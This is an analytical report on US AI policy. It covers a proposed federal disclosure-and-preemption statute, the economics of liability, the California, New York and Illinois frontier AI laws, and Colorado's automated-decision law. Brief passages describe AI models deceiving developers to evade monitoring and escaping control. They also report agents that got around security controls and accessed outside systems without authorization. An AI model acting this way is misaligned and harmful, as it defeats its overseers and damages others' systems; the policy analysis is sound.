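Section 5 imposes two disclosure duties. The first applies to developers of language models made mainly for children, and to developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors may foreseeably use. They must publish a "model behavior specification" describing how the model should behave, which rules it must never break, and whose instructions take priority in a conflict. An annex must describe any measures to prevent sexual content, assistance with self-harm, and unlawful contact with minors, along with age checks, parental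 controls and test results.

The other duty, publishing a safety framework, applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the past 36 months. In the framework, a company must explain how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what results would make it stop training or releasing a model, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and who is responsible. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack, conduct by the model that would be a serious crime if a human did it, or a model's escape from control. The last two go beyond the human misuse that Ball describes in his essay.

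The two duties have different triggers because they are suited to different companies. Ball's examples are Character.AI and Safe Superintelligence. Character.AI's companion chatbots probably have enough users to trigger the first duty, but its research budget is probably too small to trigger the second. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but plans no public product until it reaches superintelligence. A spending test is easy to apply, but it would not cover a company that reached a dangerous capability on a small budget.

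Each developer would write its own framework and choose its own limits, and no agency would have to approve them. Failing to publish a framework would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the FTC could punish. The draft doesn't expressly require a company to follow its framework, although breaking a published promise might itself be deceptive. Ball thinks detailed government instructions would cause more problems than they solved, and that publishing a framework would be a small burden because most frontier developers already write such documents.

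Section 6 creates the three-year "learning period." States could not adopt or enforce laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health, insofar as those obligations regulate how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. States would keep their generally applicable laws and could regulate businesses and people who use AI, for example by barring a school from using a chatbot or telling therapists how to use one. After three years the limit on states would end, but the federal disclosure duties would remain.

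This is much narrower than the ten-year bar that the Senate rejected, but the wording leaves some odd results:

- Catastrophic risk is not one of the four subjects. A state could not make a developer publish a safety assessment, yet it could apparently order the developer to run particular safety tests, unless a court found that the order obstructed the federal act.
- A company that both builds a chatbot and offers it to the public is a developer and a deployer at once. Ball says states could not make developers "change their systems simply to serve customers in the state," but the text might allow a rule on how the company operates its service.
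- Ball's summary says that states could not enact new laws in the four areas. The text also forbids enforcement, so it is unclear whether a state could keep applying a law it had already passed.

Courts would also have to decide which laws are generally applicable. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), from the legal research institute LawAI, found no cases that did much to clarify what the phrase would mean for AI. Bullock thought Ball's draft struck approximately the right balance and did a better job than other public proposals of defining what it would preempt. But he considered the mental-health category far too broad, because it would block harmless or useful local laws as well as the laws on AI therapy that Ball probably had in mind. He also suggested that the preemption last two years instead of three, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before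 he wrote.

### Why liability may fail for catastrophes

Ball's economic argument is that a company cannot lose more than it has. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion when he wrote, so a successful lawsuit would bankrupt it and still leave 84% of the damage unpaid.

The problem is worse for smaller companies. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could cause $500 billion of harm. It can lose at most $20 billion, or 4% of the harm. Suppose the chance of this disaster in the coming year is 1%, and a safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would lower the expected harm to society by half a percent of $500 billion, which is $2.5 billion. It would lower the company's own expected loss by half a percent of $20 billion, which is $100 million. If the safeguard costs $300 million, it is well worth the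 money for society, but shareholders would expect to lose money by paying for it.

Larger damages awards don't help once the company has lost everything. Insurance helps only up to the amount an insurer can and will pay. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue argues that whether a firm should pay for all the harm its product causes depends on the nature of the remaining risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. A frontier developer can reduce the risk of a catastrophe but may find nobody able to insure the full loss.

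The victims may also struggle to prove fault. In Ball's example, a criminal carries out the attack, so the victims would have to persuade a court that the developer shares the blame. If the developer had released the model for download, Ball's "material control" factor might weaken the victims' case.

Ball goes too far, though, when he concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if doing so is costly. An $800 billion company that halved a 1% risk of bankruptcy would save an expected $4 billion, so it would buy the $300 million safeguard. It would refuse one that cost $10 billion, even though halving the risk of a $5 trillion disaster would be worth $25 billion to society. One of Ball's readers added that investors and insurers should offer better terms to companies they consider safe, which gives companies another reason to be careful.

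The argument therefore shows that liability gives too little protection against catastrophes, especially those caused by companies with few assets, but not that disclosure would provide the missing protection. Publishing a safety framework does not increase what the company in the example can lose, so the $300 million safeguard remains a bad investment for its shareholders unless customers, investors or the government react to what they read. If Ball's economic argument is right, it supports stronger measures than his draft contains, such as required safeguards or outside checks with consequences.

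### Ordinary harms, and where the contrast weakens

Most pricing and hiring harms, by contrast, look small enough for the company responsible to pay for. Suppose a company worth $2 billion sells hiring software that unlawfully rejects 5,000 applicants and costs each of them $20,000. The total is $100 million, or 5% of the company's value. The company can pay all of that, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a good reason to test the software.

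This works only if the victims sue, and many won't. If a shopping app overcharges ten million customers by $5 each, the company could easily repay the $50 million, but few people will go to court over $5. If only 4% of the customers get their money back, the company pays for 4% of the harm, the same share as the bankrupt developer in the earlier example, and its incentive to avoid the harm is just as weak.

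The same is true of harms that people can't see. A rejected applicant rarely learns how the software ranked the others, and a shopper sees only the price they are offered. Hedges (2026) told a Senate committee that companies set prices using personal data they collect without informed consent, and that they are not transparent about how they collect or use it. Hedges did not object to prices that change with demand.

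These failures are easier to repair than a catastrophe. A court or a legislature can multiply the damages to make up for the victims who never sue, and a state attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone. A law can also require companies to disclose the practice. Ball's draft would let a state require a shop to tell customers that it sets prices from their data, because the shop uses AI rather than developing it. But for three years it would stop a state from requiring the developer of hiring software to disclose its tests for bias, even though such disclosure is one of the simpler remedies for a harm that victims can't detect.

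Some harms fall outside existing law. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a law-review article, argues that pricing algorithms may let sellers take a massive amount of money from consumers even if they never collude, in which case antitrust law cannot help. An extra $10 a year from each of about 130 million American households would total $1.3 billion. That exceeds the dollar threshold in Ball's draft, but the draft would not count it as a catastrophe because it involves no weapon, cyberattack, crime or loss of control. Libertarians may reply that a lawful price a customer agrees to is not a harm, so the disagreement is about what counts as harm, not whether courts can remedy it.

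The contrast is even weaker for small companies, because liability's deterrent effect depends on the size of the harm relative to the company's assets. A chatbot start-up worth $30 million that faced twenty justified claims of $10 million each could pay only 15% of the total. By Ball's reasoning, liability would deter this start-up slightly less than it deters Anthropic in his example, where Anthropic could pay 16%.

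### Whether a narrow federal role would stay narrow

The free-market objection is that any federal role will grow. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) replied to Ball that verification organizations only look like an alternative to government. They need licenses, access to companies' private systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, all of which in practice requires a strong enforcement system. They would also depend on fees from the companies they judge, as credit-rating agencies do. Because AI systems keep changing, the checks would tend to become continuous supervision.

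Stout would instead write clear rules against particular kinds of misuse and monitor who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps the way banks verify their customers. He also wants defensive AI to spread widely. Targeting misuse and access is more precise than checking whole systems. But a provider can't screen users once it has released a model for download. Someone would also have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and that requires some of the testing Stout hopes to avoid.

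Ball answers that the government will intervene whether or not anyone invites it to. In the June 2026 interview, he cited a new federal program for testing models 30 days before release, which was voluntary but mostly classified and run mainly by intelligence agencies. He also cited export controls on frontier models, imposed with about 90 minutes' notice. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk that could have prompted either step, so both support his prediction.

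They don't show that Ball's draft statute would have helped. The draft says it does not limit any other applicable federal law, so the government could have imposed the same export controls even if the draft had been in force. Ball wants rules that restrain the national-security agencies, but the draft imposes duties on companies and limits on states.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) supports part of Ball's reasoning. Winter and Bullock compare advanced AI to nuclear technology, where even people who think the government overregulated power plants don't want a free market in bombs. They argue that if some government oversight is inevitable, an unprepared government may regulate too harshly or otherwise badly, and that building expertise takes years. But they want to spend heavily on public agencies, while Ball puts more trust in private bodies.

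In the comments on Ball's June 2026 follow-up proposal on Hyperdimensional, several readers thought he trusts private bodies too much. Some objected that checking a company against a framework it wrote itself is circular. According to one of them, Ball concedes this and expects better standards to emerge with experience. Another reader, with long experience in government, wanted Congress to create a commission for frontier AI, arguing that someone has to decide who may use the most dangerous capabilities and that a standards body cannot. Someone else replied that such an agency would be only as fair and consistent as the administration running it.

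A reader of the earlier essay complained that Ball's formula was too vague to mean anything, and that rules on frontier AI serve companies like Anthropic by driving out cheaper open models. The second complaint has little force against the draft statute, which requires large developers to publish documents and does not forbid open release. Ball also denies that he is secretly pursuing regulatory capture. He wrote both the statute and the earlier essay before he joined OpenAI. He wrote his later work as an employee of a company with a stake in AI regulation, though he presents *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, as his own view.

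### Three years without state rules in exchange for disclosure

Critics who want more protection can object that the trade is uneven. The draft replaces state disclosure rules with a federal one, but it exempts developers from new state duties on discrimination and pricing for three years without a federal replacement. Bullock's principle that preemption should match federal policy would therefore justify only the disclosure part, although he accepts that Congress may sometimes decide that nobody should regulate a narrow area.

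*The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein 2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act on AI. Under Ball's draft, Congress would have acted, but a state that considered disclosure inadequate would have to wait to act. In *When it Comes to AI Policy*, a New York state senator objects that the 2025 bar would stop states from acting against discriminatory lending. This objection applies only partly to Ball's draft, under which a state could regulate the lender but could not require the software's developer to test it for bias. An article in Just Security objects that preserving only generally applicable state laws assumes that AI can be governed like other digital technologies. Ball's draft would also preserve state laws on the use of AI.

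Readers on Hyperdimensional asked why Ball would protect algorithmic pricing. A reply that appears to be his said that banning it would lead to "utterly Stalinist outcomes." Another reader answered that America was no more Stalinist before the technology existed. The exchange left out the more moderate option of restricting only prices based on personal data, which is the practice Hedges objects to. It also overstated the clause's importance, because laws on pricing can apply to sellers, and the draft would still let states regulate them.

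Asked about disclosure, Ball said that a federal law traditionally displaces state laws on the same subject. That overstates the doctrine, given the presumption in favor of state law. He makes a better practical argument that conflicting state mandates would be wasteful and that a disclosure rule can become an indirect way of telling companies what to do. He gives the example of climate laws that in effect require companies to report how much fossil fuel they replaced with solar power that year.

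### Harms to children and unequal treatment

The last objection is that harm to a child or unequal treatment matters just as much when each incident is small. Conservatives and progressives can both make this argument. The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) reported that lawmakers in 27 states had introduced hundreds of online child-safety bills in the first half of 2026, and its title says that Congress "must earn" a single standard. People who regard equal treatment as a right can make the same argument about discrimination, since a right doesn't depend on how many people lose it at once.

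Ball acknowledges that these harms matter. He wrote in *Be It Enacted* that American families care most about matters such as how a model responds to a child who is thinking of suicide, and he designed the behavior specification to make companies explain publicly how their models handle them. His case for treating catastrophes separately rests largely on national defense and the limits of liability, as well as the number of victims. He can also point out that states would keep their civil-rights and consumer laws.

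But the draft makes "no normative declarations," as Ball says, about what a model should do for that child. A company could comply by publishing an annex saying it takes no measures to protect minors. Bad publicity might shame the company into doing better, and a court might hold it liable after an injury. For three years, however, a state could not require developers to build in protection against self-harm when they train or release a model.

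## State laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted laws requiring the largest AI developers to make disclosures much like those Ball proposed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws let companies write their own safety rules but require them to publish those rules, and only Illinois will also require an outside audit.

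### The bill California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. As Ball and Rozenshtein described it that June, the bill would have created a new state regulator and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" under oath that such a model could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. The bill also placed duties on companies that run computing clusters and included a "kill switch" provision for shutting models down, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

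Ball and Rozenshtein asked what it would mean for a model to "cause" damage. If a Russian speaker uses ChatGPT to write a phishing email to an American power plant and a blackout follows, it is unclear whether OpenAI caused it. The attack might leave no record of what the attacker asked the model to do, so a court might never learn how much the model helped.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that emphasized transparency. The next month, Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to require more disclosure and protect whistleblowers, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

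Under the new approach, disclosure is partly a way for governments to learn what to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, presents this as a way to ease the choice between regulating too early and too late. Companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check and use in later rules.

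### What the three laws require

In California and New York, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports the same revenue threshold for Illinois.

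A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires the framework to cover mostly the same topics as in Ball's draft, including dangerous capabilities and the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also explain how the company manages risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

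It is illegal for a company to violate its own framework, a point Ball's draft left open. But the company may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's frameworks and reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Both states also require developers to report any "critical safety incident," which they define in the same way. It can be any of these:

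- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

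The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law and would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under a deal with the governor, the legislature rewrote the act to resemble California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text, also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. The large developers pay for the office, and each must file a statement that names its main owners and renew it every two years.

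Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). CSIS reports that New York dropped a requirement for outside checks after fierce opposition, and that California lawmakers added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it.

The table compares the main differences. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Illinois penalty is less certain because Tech Jacks Solutions, which gave the figure, said it still needed to be checked against the bill.

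| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
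| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Reportedly $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for missing filings and fees | Attorney general and state emergency agency |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three laws gives an injured person a new right to sue.

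In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report comparing the laws, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release. Such support is unusual from a libertarian group that wanted Congress to bar most state AI laws.

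Critics think the law requires too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had similarly described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it adds little to the weak incentives that liability already gives companies to prevent a catastrophe.

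### The case for leaving this risk to Congress

A catastrophe can cross state borders, which is a reason for national rules but doesn't imply that state rules will be too strict. A legislature that answers only to its own voters might well do too little about harm to people elsewhere.

Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that a state could regulate AI safety well. California had a $60 billion budget deficit when they wrote, and they questioned whether it could hire enough experts on state salaries. State legislators also lack access to classified intelligence, so they can't easily weigh safety rules against the damage they might do to an industry that matters for national security. Ball and Rozenshtein compared AI models to electrical outlets and cellular networks, whose technical standards are the same across the country. They argued that Congress should not wait to see whether state rules became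 too burdensome, because companies plan their investments years ahead and even a short delay might do lasting damage.

Their most basic objection, like Frazier's, was that one state would set policy for people who can't vote there. Any safety rule gives up some benefit to avoid some risk, and because most of the leading AI companies are in California, its legislature could make that tradeoff for the whole country.

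Ball and Rozenshtein also suggested that Congress may have deliberately declined to regulate models. In 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a plan that favored research spending and the enforcement of existing laws. It asked committees only to work out when testing before release might be justified. If Congress did choose not to regulate models, states that regulate them are overriding that choice. But the plan was not a law, and Congress can stop the states only by passing a law.

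The objection that one state should not decide for the whole country applied strongly to SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market everywhere if its developer was unwilling to swear that it was safe. The objection applies much less to SB 53, which does not require changes to the models, although the rest of the country may share some of the companies' costs.

### Bullock's argument from capacity

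In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) makes a different argument for federal law, which applies even if the state laws do no harm. Bullock argues that AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and perhaps within two, and that the government may then have to regulate it heavily. Only the federal government has the staff, money and legal authority to do that, and its agencies would need time to prepare. Bullock therefore thinks Congress should start now, even if the first federal rules do little more than the state laws already do.

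His first example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk often warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, yet xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", a short and general description of its safety practices. California cannot realistically make xAI publish as much as its competitors do, but a federal agency could if it had the power to set a minimum quality for these documents.

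This is partly a problem with how California wrote the law. The legislature could amend SB 53 to require more detail, and New York's new office can already write rules. Bullock doubts that this would be enough, because a state financial regulator may face practical and constitutional limits in supervising software companies on the other side of the country, and it would need people who can tell a serious risk assessment from a superficial one. Keshav Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would spare each state from collecting the same information, but the states would still need people who understand it.

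Bullock's other example is the Illinois audit, for which the company hires and pays its own auditor. SB 315 requires only that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, and it gives no state agency explicit power to define these requirements. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. The main deterrent to choosing a lenient auditor would be the chance of a lawsuit after something went wrong. He thinks the audit provisions are well designed, but that Illinois lacks the means to run such a program for companies in other states. Under the federal draft he prefers, an agency would license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest.

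There may also be too few auditors to hire. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that there is no independent private market for these checks yet, so the government should do them itself at first. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods and train staff but doesn't change who pays them.

Bullock's argument is a convincing reason to build a capable federal agency, but a much weaker reason to remove state laws before that agency is working. He acknowledges that his plan depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. He would accept losing the three state laws in exchange for strong federal rules on the same subjects, but he opposes the June 2026 federal draft as written because it would also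 displace many other state laws.

### The states' answer

State officials say they acted because the federal government did not. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that when Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. The California and New York laws also leave room for federal rules by letting a state office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as the state's own, although New York would still require a copy of each report.

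The laws are similar enough that the usual complaint about a patchwork of state rules is weak here. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find minor but meaningful differences between the two states' laws and consider their agreement more important. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), stresses the differences and describes New York's law as one more unique state standard. But a company can meet both reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours. The Illinois audit adds a larger cost, though a company that operates nationwide pays for it only once.

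Federal proposals have borrowed heavily from state laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's frontier provisions closely track the three laws. The same month, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask Congress to make these duties national if it expected them to cripple the company.

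CSIS sees this as evidence that states work well as test beds, since the heaviest proposals failed and more modest ones became law. But this shows only which bills can pass, not whether they make people safer. CSIS also attributes the agreement among these laws partly to the many companies, researchers and advocacy groups that helped shape all of them, so the three laws are closer to one experiment than to three. It describes the measures they share as the least that everyone involved could accept.

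### What compliance has shown since January 2026

xAI's framework shows that SB 53 has not been hard to comply with. According to the law's findings, the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much safer the law has made those developers. Its clearest effect is that a company can no longer quietly abandon a promise in its framework, because the attorney general can enforce the promise until the company publishes a change.

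The public can't yet judge how well incident reporting works. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians cannot obtain the reports through public-records requests, and that even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymized summary in 2027, and New York's office will follow in 2028.

SB 53's coverage is also uncertain. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that only three models, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, had passed 10^26 calculations by May 2026. If that count is complete, the law does not cover Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would then also apply to SB 53, which he signed. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions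 every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

The serious incidents of July 2026 exposed a gap in what companies have to report. Ziosi and colleagues write that during the law's first year, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of AI agents getting around security controls and compromising another organization's systems.

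A break-in like that may not count as a critical safety incident. If nobody is killed or hurt and the damage is far below a billion dollars, it doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of incident. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its own developer, and an agent can attack someone else's servers without doing that. If the agents were running inside the company, the company might mention the episode in its confidential summary of internal risks, but perhaps not until months later. New York's shorter deadline won't help, because it applies to the same four kinds of incident. The European Union's code of practice does cover this case, and CSIS reports that the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

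Legislators could close this gap by adding serious intrusions to the list, which would burden companies little. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom went much further on November 18, 2026, proposing minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a cap on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) and emergency power for the state to shut AI down (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). CSIS had concluded only a few months earlier that shutdown requirements had lost support.

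These proposals would address the criticism that SB 53 has no minimum standard and no outside check. They would also make Ball and Rozenshtein's objection much stronger. A cap on self-improvement would limit the models available to everyone, and if California shut down a model that a company runs for the whole country, people in Texas would probably lose it too.

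## Colorado's law on discrimination by automated decision systems

Colorado enacted the first broad state AI law in May 2024, four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It dealt with discrimination in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and would have required companies to check their software for bias before anyone complained. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it, xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a milder law that mostly requires notices and explanations.

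### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or was a substantial factor in one. These decisions concerned education, employment, financial services, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if its output helped with the decision and could have changed the result. Software that ranked job applicants would therefore usually have counted, even when a manager made the final choice.

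The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" included disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. On the natural reading, the word "unlawful" limited the definition to gaps between groups that some other law already forbade.

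Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for bias and how they should and shouldn't use the product. A deployer had to:

- run a risk-management program, and assess each system's impact every year and after any major change
- tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in the decision
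- give anyone it turned down the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible
- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a company that followed these steps would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The Colorado General Assembly let deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees skip the program and the assessments if they used the product as its developer intended, didn't train it on their own data and passed on any assessment the developer had given them. These small deployers still had to use reasonable care and provide notices, reasons and appeals.

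Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act "with reservations." According to DLA Piper (2024), he objected that it regulated results "regardless of intent," when the usual practice is to prohibit discriminatory conduct, and that it created a complex compliance regime with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he also worried about a patchwork of state rules. His point about intent is overstated because federal employment law has covered unintended effects since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, although the act's duty to look for such effects was new.

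### What replaced it

The 2024 act's duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the date to June 30, 2026. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) still considered reform uncertain that spring. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who had sponsored the 2024 act, introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The 2024 act had passed the House by 41 to 22 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The replacement passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

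The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). It doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination. CFO Dive attributes the rewrite to state officials' concerns about innovation and competition.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Eight areas | Seven; legal services dropped |
| Role of the software | Could have changed the outcome | Affected the outcome, as more than a trivial factor |
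| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| Assessment by deployers | Every year | None |
| After a refusal | Principal reasons, correction, appeal | Description of the software's role within 30 days, correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Partly exempt below 50 employees | No exemption based on size |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

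The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to describe the decision and the software's role in it, and to explain how to request more information, such as the product's name and the types and sources of the data. The deployer no longer has to give the principal reasons for the decision, so an applicant could learn that a ranking program had used her work history without learning why it ranked her low. These requirements fall short of the sponsors' statement that people who lose a job or a home to automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*).

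The new act is clearer than the old one about liability, though. It states that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and it divides liability between them according to fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product as the developer intended. A contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The act should make it easier for victims to sue the developer as well as the employer or landlord that used the software.

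Enforcement looks limited, because the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming it would need four-tenths of one additional employee. The department's draft rules have also drawn complaints from business and consumer groups. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and complained that the state had not estimated what compliance would cost. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules.

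### The lawsuit

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the 2024 act. The complaint made six constitutional claims and called the development of an AI model a form of expression, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* groups the arguments under four headings:

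- The act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech and by favoring some viewpoints over others.
- It regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce.
- Its key terms were too vague.
- It violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court agreed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* described this as the Trump administration's first court action to limit state power over AI. The president had set up a litigation task force for that purpose in December 2025. The Justice Department made only the equal-protection argument. It objected to the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and to an exemption for discrimination meant to advance diversity. The act defined this exemption as covering AI used solely for "expanding an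 applicant, customer, or participant pool" to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The two sides then agreed to wait because the legislature might change the law. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a pause that protected companies from penalties until two weeks after any ruling on a preliminary injunction. Polis signed the replacement law on May 14. These steps left open whether a state may require companies to prevent disparate impact. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit might also delay the new act. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the suit was continuing.

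The new act contains neither of the provisions the Justice Department attacked, so most of the original dispute no longer applies. xAI could still argue that the required notices and documentation compel speech. It made the same argument against California's law on disclosing training data, but a federal district court denied its request to block that law, and xAI appealed. It is hard to say how much the suit contributed to the repeal in Colorado, since Polis had wanted changes to the original act from the day he signed it.

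### What a gap between groups proves

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and screening software passes 500 of the men and 350 of the women. Dividing the lower selection rate, 35%, by the higher, 50%, gives 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible disparate impact.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap when each group has 1,000 people. If each group had only 20, the same rates would mean 10 men and 7 women, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about four times in ten. A small employer can therefore fail the test without having done anything wrong.

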